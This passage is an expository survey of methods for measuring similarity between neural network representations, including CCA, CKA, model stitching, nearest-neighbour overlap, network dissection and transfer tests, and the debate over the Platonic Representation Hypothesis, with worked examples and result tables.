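Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) first finds the most strongly correlated pair of weighted sums of neurons, one from each layer. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. The score is usually the average of these correlations. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017, first reduces each layer to its main principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Researchers often keep enough components to cover 99% of the variance, which removes directions that may be mostly noise.

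Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y be tables of activations with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each neuron's mean. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in M. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other. One can get the same number by comparing inputs instead. For each layer, make a table of the dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs, which shows how similar the layer makes them. CKA is then the cosine of the angle between the two tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it, and lies between 0 and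 1.

In the earlier two-feature example, network A has neurons f₁ and f₂, and network B has the mixtures (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2. Over the four inputs, the dot product between any A neuron and any B neuron is 2√2 or −2√2, so the four squares sum to 32. Within each network, a neuron's dot product is 4 with itself and 0 with the other neuron, so ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are both √(4² + 4²) = √32. Linear CKA is therefore 32 / (√32 × √32) = 1, even though no pair of neurons has a correlation above 0.71. Network C, with neurons f₁ and 10f₂, has a lower CKA with A even though each of its neurons correlates perfectly with one of A's, because its larger neuron dominates the similarities.

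| Networks | Best single-neuron correlation | CCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe the procedure. One runs an input through the first k layers of network f, passes the result through a map h, and feeds it into the later layers of network g:

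F(x) = g_later( h( f_early(x) ) ).

The map h is linear plus a constant, and training adjusts only h. If F performs well, the layers are compatible up to such a map. Lenc and Vedaldi used this method in 2015 and found that the early layers of convolutional networks are more interchangeable than the later ones.

Stitching can succeed in one direction and fail in the other. If f represents three features and g uses only two of them, h can discard the third, but g's activations can't supply it to f. Successful stitching from f to g therefore shows that f's layer contains the information g uses in a form h can extract, though f's layer may contain much more.

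CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear change to a layer, and so does SVCCA if it keeps the same directions. Stitching also allows for any such change, because the map h can undo it. CKA stays the same only under rotations and reflections of the activation space, which include reordering the neurons, and when all activations are multiplied by the same number.

The next layer's weights can absorb any invertible linear change, which seems to favour CCA, since it ignores such changes. Kornblith and colleagues give two arguments against ignoring them. First, if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, a linear map can usually turn its activations into any pattern, so a score that ignores linear maps cannot distinguish one such layer from another. Second, they argue that scale carries information, because networks with different seeds develop similar large principal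 components and training depends on the scale of activations. But in Theiss and colleagues' analysis, rescaling neurons changed the similarities between inputs without changing what the network computes. Whether CKA is the better choice therefore depends on whether training tends to produce the same scales or arbitrary ones.

### Layers at corresponding depths

Kornblith and colleagues tested these scores on ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. For each layer in one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy and checked whether it was in the same position. Random guessing would pick the matching layer about one time in ten.

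| Score | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA, averaging squared correlations | 15.1% |
| SVCCA, averaging correlations | 9.9% |
| CCA, averaging squared correlations | 10.6% |
| CCA, averaging correlations | 1.4% |

CKA doesn't use the layers' positions, so its success is good evidence that the copies develop similar geometries in the same order. It doesn't show that the matched layers are nearly identical, since the corresponding layer only has to score higher than the others. In transformers, all the scores did reasonably well on this test, and a version of CCA was among the best.

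Here "similar depth" means absolute depth, so layer 5 should match layer 5, but that can't hold for networks with different numbers of layers. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to compare shallower and deeper networks, with and without residual connections (which add a block's input to its output). Their results suggested that the deeper network's extra layers fit between those of the shallower one, so a layer in the shallow network corresponds to a higher-numbered layer in the deep one, at a roughly similar relative depth. The result is about the order of layers and doesn't imply that a layer 40% of the way through one network must match a layer exactly 40% of the way through another.

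Even relative depth can be misleading. In a network with eight times the original depth, more than half the layers closely resembled the last one. Kornblith and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, and accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. A layer in the middle of this network was already at the stage that a shallower network reaches near its end. The similarity between layers also depends on where one reads the activations. In a residual network with 62 layers, the outputs of different blocks resembled one another, but activations inside the blocks did not.

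Some comparisons find a larger effect of architecture. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks on three tasks using SVCCA and CKA. The networks clustered by architecture with both measures.

The similarities between neurons in a layer can sometimes reveal what each neuron does. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, then shuffled the ten output neurons and tried to identify them. He calculated the similarity between every pair of neurons' incoming weights and looked for the order that best fitted the average pattern in other networks. This identified every output neuron in networks trained with dropout, but only 38% in networks trained without it. The method also worked well between networks with three different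 arrangements of hidden layers. However, the training labels fix each output neuron's role in advance, whereas hidden neurons have no assigned roles and so may not form a pattern that is shared across networks.

### A few shared dimensions among many

The success of CKA seems to conflict with *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, which found very little overlap between the middle layers of networks with different seeds. Both results can be true because CKA gives much more weight to directions with high variance. If λᵢ and μⱼ are the variances along the principal components of two layers, and cᵢⱼ is the correlation between component i of one layer and component j of the other, then

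CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ cᵢⱼ² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² × Σⱼ μⱼ²).

Suppose that two layers each have 100 components. They share five, each with a variance of 100. The other 95 in each layer have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated with the other layer. The layers then look almost identical by CKA, which is 50,000 / 50,095, or 0.998, but almost unrelated by CCA, since their average canonical correlation is only 0.05.

Real networks show a similar pattern. Kornblith and colleagues found that two CIFAR-10 networks mainly shared their highest-variance components. In the last layer before the output, which has 64 neurons, the networks shared about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

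Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, looked for shared dimensions one at a time. They analysed more than 200,000 principal components from layers throughout many vision networks. One set of networks contained 20 copies of the same network with different seeds. A second contained 19 architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and MLP-Mixers, all trained to classify ImageNet photographs. A third varied the training task.

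They found the components with about 72,000 photographs and tested them on 872 others. For each component, they used the activations of another network to predict its value for each photograph. They fitted the weights on four fifths of the photographs and measured the correlation between prediction and actual value on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every fifth. The universality score is the median correlation over all the other networks in the set:

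universality of d = medianₘ corr( d, prediction of d from network m ).

Most components had universality scores near zero, but a small group scored close to 1. The pattern was much the same whether the networks differed in seed or architecture. This explains how networks can share important dimensions and still look very different, since most of their components are specific to one network. The shared components tend to have high variance, so they can dominate comparisons of distances between images. However, some of the ten highest-variance components had low universality scores.

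Chen and Bonner found highly universal components at every depth they sampled. Their prediction of each component could use activations from all the sampled layers of the other network, so a component from a late layer might be predictable from an early one. The finding is therefore not evidence that layers at the same depth correspond.

Some universal components reflect the photographs rather than training, since untrained networks with different random weights also shared components, such as ones for broad gradients of light and dark. To test whether training adds more, Chen and Bonner took the 100 most universal components from the layer before the output in networks trained on different tasks. They used these components to place photographs on a two-dimensional map, then compared the distances on the map with how similar the photographs' captions were. The correlation was 0.35, compared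 with 0.03 for the most universal components of untrained networks and zero for the least universal components of the trained ones. The shared components of trained networks therefore include information about what the photographs show. But each component is a mixture of many neurons, so this doesn't imply that the networks share individual neurons.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues made a stronger claim, that networks with different training objectives, data and types of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". They named this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive. It predicts that better models should be more alike, even if one was trained only on images and the other only on text.

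Their main score is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input i, find its k nearest neighbours in each model's activation space, N(i) and M(i), and calculate the share that the two sets have in common:

overlap = average over i of |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k.

The score depends only on which inputs are neighbours, so two models can get a perfect score even if the distances between inputs differ. Huh and colleagues used this score on 78 vision models and found that those which did well on more tasks were also more similar. To compare vision models with language models, they gave the vision model 1,024 Wikipedia images and the language model their captions. The score then measured whether two images were neighbours when their captions were. It was generally higher for better language models.

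The agreement was much greater than chance but far from complete. For one typical pair of models, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 with k = 10, which means that an image and its caption share between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours on average. Unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

### Correcting for chance similarity

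Chance affects some scores much more than others. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger models can appear more similar without having more in common. One is width. If two layers of d neurons have completely unrelated random activations, their linear CKA on n inputs is about

d / (n + d).

With 4,096 neurons and 1,024 inputs, this baseline is 0.8. It is usually lower for real layers because their neurons correlate with one another, but it still tends to rise with width. This may partly explain Kornblith and colleagues' earlier finding that CKA between networks rose towards 1 as the networks became wider. The baseline for nearest-neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), whatever the width.

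The other problem is that deeper models have more chances of a high score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the data. They randomly reassign the captions to the images, recalculate the scores for all pairs of layers and record the highest. Repeating this many times shows what scores to expect without any real correspondence. If τ is the 95th percentile of the results and s is the original score, the corrected score is

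max[ (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ].

For example, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5, and 0 if τ is 0.6 or more. A perfect score remains 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Some correlation remains for CKA, but most of the original evidence from it seems to come from width and depth.

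### Neighbours and distances

Unlike CKA, nearest-neighbour overlap considers only nearby inputs and ignores exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) examines which of these two differences matters, using a global score that also ignores exact distances. The score is based on each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the shortest total length, and measures the share of links that appear in both models' trees. After a correction for chance, it rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

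They then required the models to agree on distances too. Each shared link received a weight of

exp( −|log D − log D′| / t ),

where D and D′ are its lengths in the two models, after adjusting for overall scale. A smaller t makes the test stricter. With t = 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.39, and the scores for neighbours and trees fell to 39% and 35% of their original values. With t = 0.01, both fell to about 6%. Some fall is inevitable under a stricter test. It is more informative that the increase with model size also faded, which suggests that larger models agree more on which inputs belong together but not on exactly how far apart they are.

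There is weaker evidence that this agreement is global. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The two scores may correlate highly partly because they measure some of the same links.

### More inputs and better captions

Koepke and colleagues argue that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and some may have little to do with the original image because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, two models can both have good matches for the same image but different ones. For a picture of a car, a vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

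Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 images and captions as queries and added more candidate neighbours. With 15 million candidates, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the additional candidates alone don't explain the fall. The overlap between vision and language models stayed stable when k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, was increased to stay at 1% of the collection. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

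Missing details in the captions could explain this, so Koepke and colleagues also tested longer captions. Agreement rose with caption length up to about 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. Image and text models still fell short of the agreement between two vision models, reaching 83% to 92% of it on CKA but only 51% to 58% on representational similarity analysis, which compares the ranking of all the distances between inputs. Three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA, much as a few shared components dominate the example with 100 components.

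It is less clear whether better language models still agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia captions. Recent models did not continue the earlier trend on reasoning and knowledge tests, though the trend partly held on tests of ordinary language prediction. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues suggest in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) that the short, noisy captions are partly responsible. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement with a vision model and performance on a general knowledge test was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions that people wrote for another set of images. The correlation was still 0.59 after a language model shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. Agreement did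 not significantly predict performance in mathematics.

These results are compatible with the finding that agreement on details is weak, because Herbst and colleagues compared only 1,024 images at a time with k = 10. They also mapped the agreement between every pair of layers. For one vision model and one language model, agreement peaked at 0.143, between layer 21 of the vision model and layer 30 of the language model. Two vision models reached 0.538, also in later layers, while two language models scored around 0.5 across many early and middle layers. The final layers were never the best match. Reporting only the highest score hides these differences and can make two models look similar when only some of their layers are.

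### Similar inputs and outliers

Shuffling corrects for chance but not for similarities among the inputs. Suppose a collection contains two almost identical copies of every photograph. Nearly any network, even an untrained one, will place the two copies next to each other, so with k = 1, two networks that have learned nothing in common would get an overlap close to 1. Shuffling the photographs for one network breaks up the pairs, so the score expected by chance is close to zero and the corrected score stays close to 1. Koepke and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their larger collections for this reason.

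Milder similarities have a milder version of the same effect. Two bright photographs may produce similar activations in many networks because of their brightness alone, as the components that Chen and Bonner found in untrained networks suggest. Gröger and colleagues describe a correction by Cui and colleagues (2022), which uses regression to remove the influence of shared input statistics from CKA and related scores. In its simplest form, such a correction predicts the similarities in each network from the similarities between the raw inputs,

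K = a + bS + R,

and compares only the remainders R. Here K contains the similarities between inputs in one layer, and S contains the similarities between the inputs before they enter the network. The result depends on how one measures S. If S compares pixels, for example, the correction may also remove something that both networks have genuinely learned to use, such as colour. Comparing the score with that of untrained networks is a simpler check, though it doesn't separate the two influences completely.

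A few extreme inputs can also raise or lower the score substantially. For two layers with one neuron each, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the neurons' outputs. If each neuron outputs 1 or −1 on 999 inputs, with no relation between them, and both output 50 on one further input, that input raises CKA from about 0 to 0.51. If the neurons instead agree on those 999 inputs, but the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 50 on the last one, CKA falls from 1 to 0.31.

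Recalculating CKA without the most extreme inputs would reveal such cases. Nearest-neighbour overlap is less sensitive to extreme inputs because one distant input can change only its own list of neighbours and one place in each of the other lists. Koepke and colleagues also scale every activation vector to the same length and cap extreme values before finding neighbours.

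## Changing the training task or the training data

Most of the evidence that whole layers agree comes from published models, which differ in training task, training data and architecture at once. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, examined 64 published vision models and found that these properties tend to occur in the same combinations. Only models trained to match images with text used the largest datasets. Every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, learned from category labels, and no image-text model was trained on either version. A difference between an image-text model and a classifier could therefore come from the task, the images or the amount of data, and adding more published models with the same combinations would not show which.

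To separate the effects of the training task and the training data, researchers have to train networks themselves and change one thing at a time. To test the task, they keep the images, architecture and training procedure the same and change only the labels or the objective. To test the data, they keep the type of task the same and change the images. Both tests need the same probing dataset for all the networks and several random seeds per condition, because networks that differ only in their seed already differ in most of their neurons. Even then, task and data are hard to separate completely. For example, scene photographs come with scene labels, so switching to them from ImageNet changes both the images and the categories the network is trained to distinguish.

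### Counting concept detectors

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed the method of labelling neurons by how much their activations overlap with marked regions of images, and used it to compare networks trained on different tasks. Their probing dataset, Broden, merges five collections of labelled images and covers objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours.

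For each neuron, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at 0.5% of positions across all the images. They enlarged the neuron's activation map to the size of each image and marked the region above the threshold. The neuron's score for a concept is the intersection over union (IoU) of these regions and the regions people labelled with the concept, with the intersection and union areas each summed over all the images.

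A neuron counts as a detector of its highest-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04. Suppose a neuron marks 100,000 pixels, the concept covers 300,000, and 40,000 pixels belong to both. The score is 40,000 / 360,000, or 0.11, so the neuron qualifies even though 60% of the pixels it marks lie outside the concept. The method also puts large concepts at a disadvantage. A neuron that marks 0.5% of the pixels can't score above 0.05 for a concept that covers 10% of them, even if every pixel it marks belongs to the concept.

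Bau and colleagues summarised each layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts with at least one detector, so ten dog detectors count once. They also asked people to check the automatic labels for an AlexNet trained on scenes. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37%, compared with 82%. Bau and colleagues kept the comparisons between networks simple by using only the last convolutional layer, where detectors of meaningful concepts are most common.

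| Change in training | Effect on detectors |
|---|---|
| Scene photographs (Places) instead of objects (ImageNet) | More unique detectors |
| Self-supervised tasks instead of labels | Many texture detectors, few object detectors |
| Adding colour to colourless images | Almost no colour detectors |
| New random starting weights | Similar number of detectors |
| No dropout | More texture detectors, fewer object detectors |
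| Batch normalisation | Far fewer detectors |

In self-supervised training, the network learns from a target taken from the data itself, such as the order of frames in a video. Bau and colleagues suggest that neurons come to represent whatever the task requires. Recognising a kitchen may require detecting several objects in it, while textures may be enough to add colour to a photograph. The self-supervised networks all had AlexNet-like designs, so architecture explains little of their difference from the AlexNets trained with labels. But several of them learned from video, so for those networks both the task and the training data differed.

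The ranking of architectures depends on the measure used. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, also compared the number of unique detectors per neuron in the layer, and VGG ranked first. Width alone can also change the number of unique detectors. When the researchers tripled the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet from 256 to 768 neurons, many more concepts gained a detector, although accuracy hardly changed. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons added few new concepts.

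These counts do not show which neurons in one network correspond to neurons in another. Three AlexNets trained from different random initializations had similar numbers of detectors, but this is compatible with the finding in *Convergent Learning* that many neurons have no close counterpart in another copy of the network. Two neurons with the same label can also behave differently. In the extended study, detectors of the same object responded to different-looking examples, both within and between networks, and one GoogLeNet neuron responded to dogs as well as horses.

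### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues tested whether neurons match concepts more often than random directions in a layer's activation space do, using the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They multiplied the layer's 256 activations at each position by a random rotation matrix, which replaced each neuron with a mixture of all 256, and scored the mixtures as if they were neurons. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. With partial rotations, the number of detectors fell as the rotation grew.

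The rotation doesn't remove any information, because the inverse rotation recovers the original activations. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* also tested whether a network could learn to use a rotated layer, by keeping the lower layers of an AlexNet fixed and retraining the upper layers from new random weights. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

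In BERT, by contrast, annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for single neurons. Part of the difference may come from the measure, since the annotators saw only ten sentences at a time, while IoU is computed over the whole dataset. For example, in the rotated AlexNet, the top images for one mixture consistently showed heads, yet its IoU for heads was lower than that of the best single neuron. The difference may also arise because BERT's final outputs don't come directly after a nonlinearity. The rotation test compares neurons only with random mixtures, so it can't show whether carefully chosen mixtures would match concepts even better.

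The test also affects how we should interpret a change in the number of detectors. A network with few object detectors may still contain the same information about objects, spread over mixtures of neurons. This could explain the effect of batch normalisation, which standardises activations during training. It greatly reduced the number of detectors, but accuracy was 50.5% with it and 50.0% without it. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate a layer.

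A rotation can't fully explain the lack of object detectors in self-supervised networks. The researchers trained linear classifiers on each network's activations to recognise new sets of images, and the classifiers trained on self-supervised networks' activations did much worse. A linear classifier can undo a rotation, so these networks must have contained less of the relevant information, or less of it in a form that a linear classifier can use.

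### Relevant, irrelevant and easy features

In ordinary photographs, researchers can't control which features predict the label. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, therefore generated images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 models to classify shape, colour or texture, while the other two features varied independently of the label. Across tasks, the architecture, starting weights and type of image stayed the same, so the main difference was the label.

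After training the network, they froze it and fitted a linear classifier, called a decoder, to predict each feature from a layer's activations. Training used seven values of each feature, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. They compared the results with those for an untrained network.

| Role of the feature in training | Decoding accuracy compared with the untrained network |
|---|---|
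| It determines the label | Higher, unless already perfect |
| It is unrelated to the label | Lower, but still above chance |
| It partly matches the feature that determines the label | Usually similar or lower, slightly higher at a 90% match |
| It and another feature both predict the label perfectly | One becomes much easier to decode than the other, which sometimes falls below its original level |

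The untrained networks already contained a lot of information about the features. A decoder could identify colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, but was less accurate for shape and least accurate for texture. When two features were equally useful, the trained networks favoured them in the same order, colour over shape and shape over texture.

Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether networks rely on an easy feature more than on one that predicts the label better. They gave small networks inputs of 32 ones and zeros. The first 16 contained an easy feature that a weighted sum can extract. The other 16 contained a difficult feature that depends on a combination of values (an exclusive-or), which no weighted sum can extract. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched only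 80% of the time. The easy feature remained fairly easy to decode when it had no relation to the label, but the difficult one could be decoded reliably only if the network used it.

This suggests that easily extracted features will recur in networks trained on different tasks, even when they are irrelevant to the task, while difficult features will depend more on the task. It also means similarity scores can be misleading. When Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to report both the easy and the difficult feature, the pattern of similarities between its representations of different inputs closely resembled that of a network trained on the easy feature alone.

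For the coloured shapes, representational similarity analysis correlated the distances between inputs in one network with the distances between the same inputs in another. Two networks trained to classify shape scored 0.624 on average, and two trained to classify texture scored 0.408. Networks trained on different tasks were less similar to each other than to an untrained network. The choice of task affected similarity much more than the choice between AlexNet and ResNet-50.

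The images were much simpler than photographs, and the tasks encouraged a network to ignore two of the three features. Hermann and Lampinen also narrowed AlexNet's later layers to 29 neurons each, which may have forced it to discard more information than a wider network would. They leave that possibility for later work. Because the decoders used whole layers, the results don't show whether any single neuron changed from encoding shape to encoding colour.

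### From general to specific layers

The idea that early layers are general and later ones specific to a task owes much to *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014). Researchers already knew that the first layer of networks trained on photographs tends to contain detectors of edges and patches of colour. Yosinski and colleagues proposed a way to measure how general any layer is.

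Suppose network A was trained on dataset A and network B on dataset B. To test how general network A's first three layers are, a researcher copies them into a new network, freezes them, and trains the remaining layers on dataset B. The copied layers are general enough for dataset B if the new network performs as well as network B, but they may be too specific to dataset A if it performs worse. Freezing might also lower performance by itself, because the remaining layers start from random weights and the copied layers can't adapt to them. As a control, the researcher repeats the procedure with layers copied from network B.

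*Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018) reports that Yosinski and colleagues' transfer test confirmed that the first layer of image networks is general and showed that the second is too. Yosinski and colleagues also found that features transferred less well between less similar datasets. But "general" here means that a layer is useful for another task. A layer could pass the test because it keeps enough information for that task, even if a network trained on that task would have developed quite different neurons.

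Guth and Ménard (2024) compared the weights of networks in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* to test more directly whether the networks learn the same thing. In a convolutional layer, each neuron has a small grid of weights, or spatial filter, for every channel in the previous layer. The grid determines which local pattern the neuron responds to in that channel, and the differences between grids determine how the neuron mixes the channels.

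Guth and Ménard trained VGG networks and calculated the principal components of all the grids of weights in each layer. From the second layer onwards, the same small set of patterns appeared at every depth. The patterns were similar for grids 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide and for networks trained on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They even appeared when the network learned random labels for the photographs. Guth and Ménard then built networks with these patterns as fixed filters, so that training could change only how the channels mix. These simplified networks kept most of the original accuracy.

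Comparing the learned mixtures is harder because the channels have no common order. Let φ(x) and φ′(x) be the activations of the same layer in two networks. Guth and Ménard found the rotation A that brings them closest together, so that φ′(x) ≈ Aφ(x). If a neuron in the next layer of the first network has weights w, an equivalent neuron in the second network needs weights w′ ≈ Aw, because then

w′ · φ′(x) ≈ Aw · Aφ(x) = w · φ(x).

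They did not look for individual pairs of equivalent neurons. Instead, they compared the covariances of the aligned weights, which describe the combinations of channels that a layer's neurons respond to as a population. After removing most of the noise left over from the random starting weights, they measured the similarity of two covariance matrices C₁ and C₂ with

‖C₁^½ C₂^½‖₁ / √(tr C₁ × tr C₂),

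where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of a matrix's singular values and tr is the sum of its diagonal entries. They rescaled this score so that 0 is the value for a random rotation of the same matrix and 1 is roughly the value for two samples of neurons from the same distribution.

Two layers can get a perfect score without sharing any neurons. Suppose one layer has two neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has two with weights (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Averaging wwᵀ over the neurons gives the same matrix for both layers, with ½ on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Networks A and B in the earlier example had the same problem, but in their activations rather than their weights.

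Guth and Ménard took the similarity between two ImageNet networks with different seeds as the highest they could expect. They then compared networks trained on different datasets, including two sets of ImageNet photographs with no categories in common. The mixtures were similar over a range of layers, and the similarity faded gradually with depth, with no single layer where the networks switched from general to specific. Guth and Ménard attribute the fading to the later layers having to become specific to the final classification.

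The comparison with random labels separates the effects of task and data unusually well, because the photographs and architecture stayed the same. Networks trained on two different sets of random labels learned similar mixtures up to about the fifth layer. A network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels had a similarity of only about 0.2. Training on random labels took four times as long, which may account for some of the difference. Still, the result suggests that the particular labels matter less than whether they relate to the content of the images.

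How much a change of task matters seems to depend on how much the tasks' useful features overlap. This may explain why the result above seems to conflict with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that networks trained on different tasks have little in common. Their tasks required a network to use one feature and ignore the others, whereas distinguishing one set of ImageNet categories probably requires many of the same features as distinguishing another.

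### What fine-tuning does to neurons

Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on new data. Because it starts from the existing weights, a researcher can check whether a particular neuron still responds to the same thing as training continues. This comparison would make no sense if the network were retrained from new random weights.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* took an AlexNet trained to classify ImageNet's objects and fine-tuned it to classify scenes, and did the reverse with an AlexNet trained on scenes. It labelled each of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer with a concept before and after fine-tuning. After the switch from objects to scenes, 139 neurons (54%) kept the same concept, as did 135 (53%) after the switch from scenes to objects.

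Many of the neurons that changed moved to a concept that resembled their original one. Of the 117 that changed in the switch to scenes, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with similar colours and 13 to a similar type of object. Only eight showed no clear similarity. Two dog detectors became detectors of horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. Neuron 15 went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and its label changed to "white" and "crystalline" in between. In the switch from scenes to ImageNet, several neurons became dog detectors, as expected, since many ImageNet categories are dog breeds.

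Fine-tuning therefore seems to reuse existing neurons for related purposes instead of replacing them at random. But it is hard to tell how many of the changes the new task caused. Labels can also change during ordinary training. In an AlexNet trained only on scenes, two neurons detected roads before they came to detect cars and airplanes. Many neurons also fit their best concept only slightly better than another, so a small change in activations could change the label. One could get a baseline by training each network on its original data for as many steps as fine-tuning took and counting how many labels change. Correlating each neuron's activations before and after fine-tuning would reveal changes that leave the label the same.

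The study did not label neurons in the layers above. The results on transfer and on weights suggest that those layers would change more, since they are more specific to the task. The upper layers can also adapt a lot on their own. In the experiment with the rotated AlexNet, they performed almost as well with completely rotated inputs after retraining. A fine-tuned network can therefore behave quite differently even if its lower neurons have barely changed.

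### The training objective and the probing dataset

The choice of probing dataset can also affect conclusions about training. Ciernik and colleagues measured the CKA similarity of every pair of their 64 vision models on 23 datasets, including everyday photographs, textures, aircraft and medical images. This gave 2,016 scores per dataset, one for each pair of models. They then calculated the correlation between the scores for every two datasets to measure how consistently the same pairs of models were more similar than others.

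The correlation between two lists of similarity scores doesn't measure how similar the models are. If three pairs of models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on one dataset and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on another, the correlation between the lists is 1, even though every score is a third lower on the second dataset.

Across all pairs of datasets, the models' similarity scores had an average correlation of 0.756. Two models that are unusually similar on one dataset are therefore likely to be similar on another, but scores on one dataset account for only about 57% of the variance in scores on the other (0.756²). Scores on the medical and aircraft images correlated least with scores on the other datasets.

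Similarities between self-supervised models were the most consistent across datasets, while those between image-text models and supervised classifiers were the least consistent. Image-text models were the most similar to one another, but their similarities were less consistent than those between self-supervised models. Convolutional networks and transformers differed little, and model size had a smaller effect than the training objective.

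Ciernik and colleagues suggest that models trained with labels or captions learn particular categories, which are less useful for images that don't contain them. Two other explanations they offer have less to do with what the models learn. The layer they used in self-supervised models may be further from the output, and the self-supervised tasks vary a great deal. Variety can raise a correlation by itself. When some pairs of models are very similar and others very different, small changes in similarity between datasets hardly affect how the pairs rank, but they can reorder pairs with nearly equal scores.

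The effect of the objective is also hard to separate from that of the training data, because these are the same published models, and models that share an objective often share other properties. Ciernik and colleagues found that dataset size had little effect among models trained on large, varied datasets, but that less varied training data noticeably affected consistency. Training one architecture on the same images with each type of objective would be a more decisive test.

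Ciernik and colleagues' results also qualify the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that better models are more alike. On datasets limited to one domain, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations, but on ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had low similarity. They suggest that ImageNet's varied photographs give models more ways to classify images correctly, for example by using the background.

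### The same information, used differently

A new task might also change how a network uses a neuron without changing what activates it. Suppose that a small edit to an image changes the activation of neuron k by δₖ, and that a unit increase in this activation changes an output score by rₖ. The edit then changes the score by approximately

Σₖ rₖ δₖ.

The δ values depend on what the neurons encode, and the r values on how the later layers use it. If an edit raises the activations of two neurons by 1 each, a score with r values of 2 and −1 rises by 1, while a score with r values of −2 and 1 falls by 1.

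In the single-author preprint *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, Shu (2026) looked for this effect in networks with fixed weights. Shu changed the task by comparing a different pair of output classes or using a different prompt, without retraining the network.

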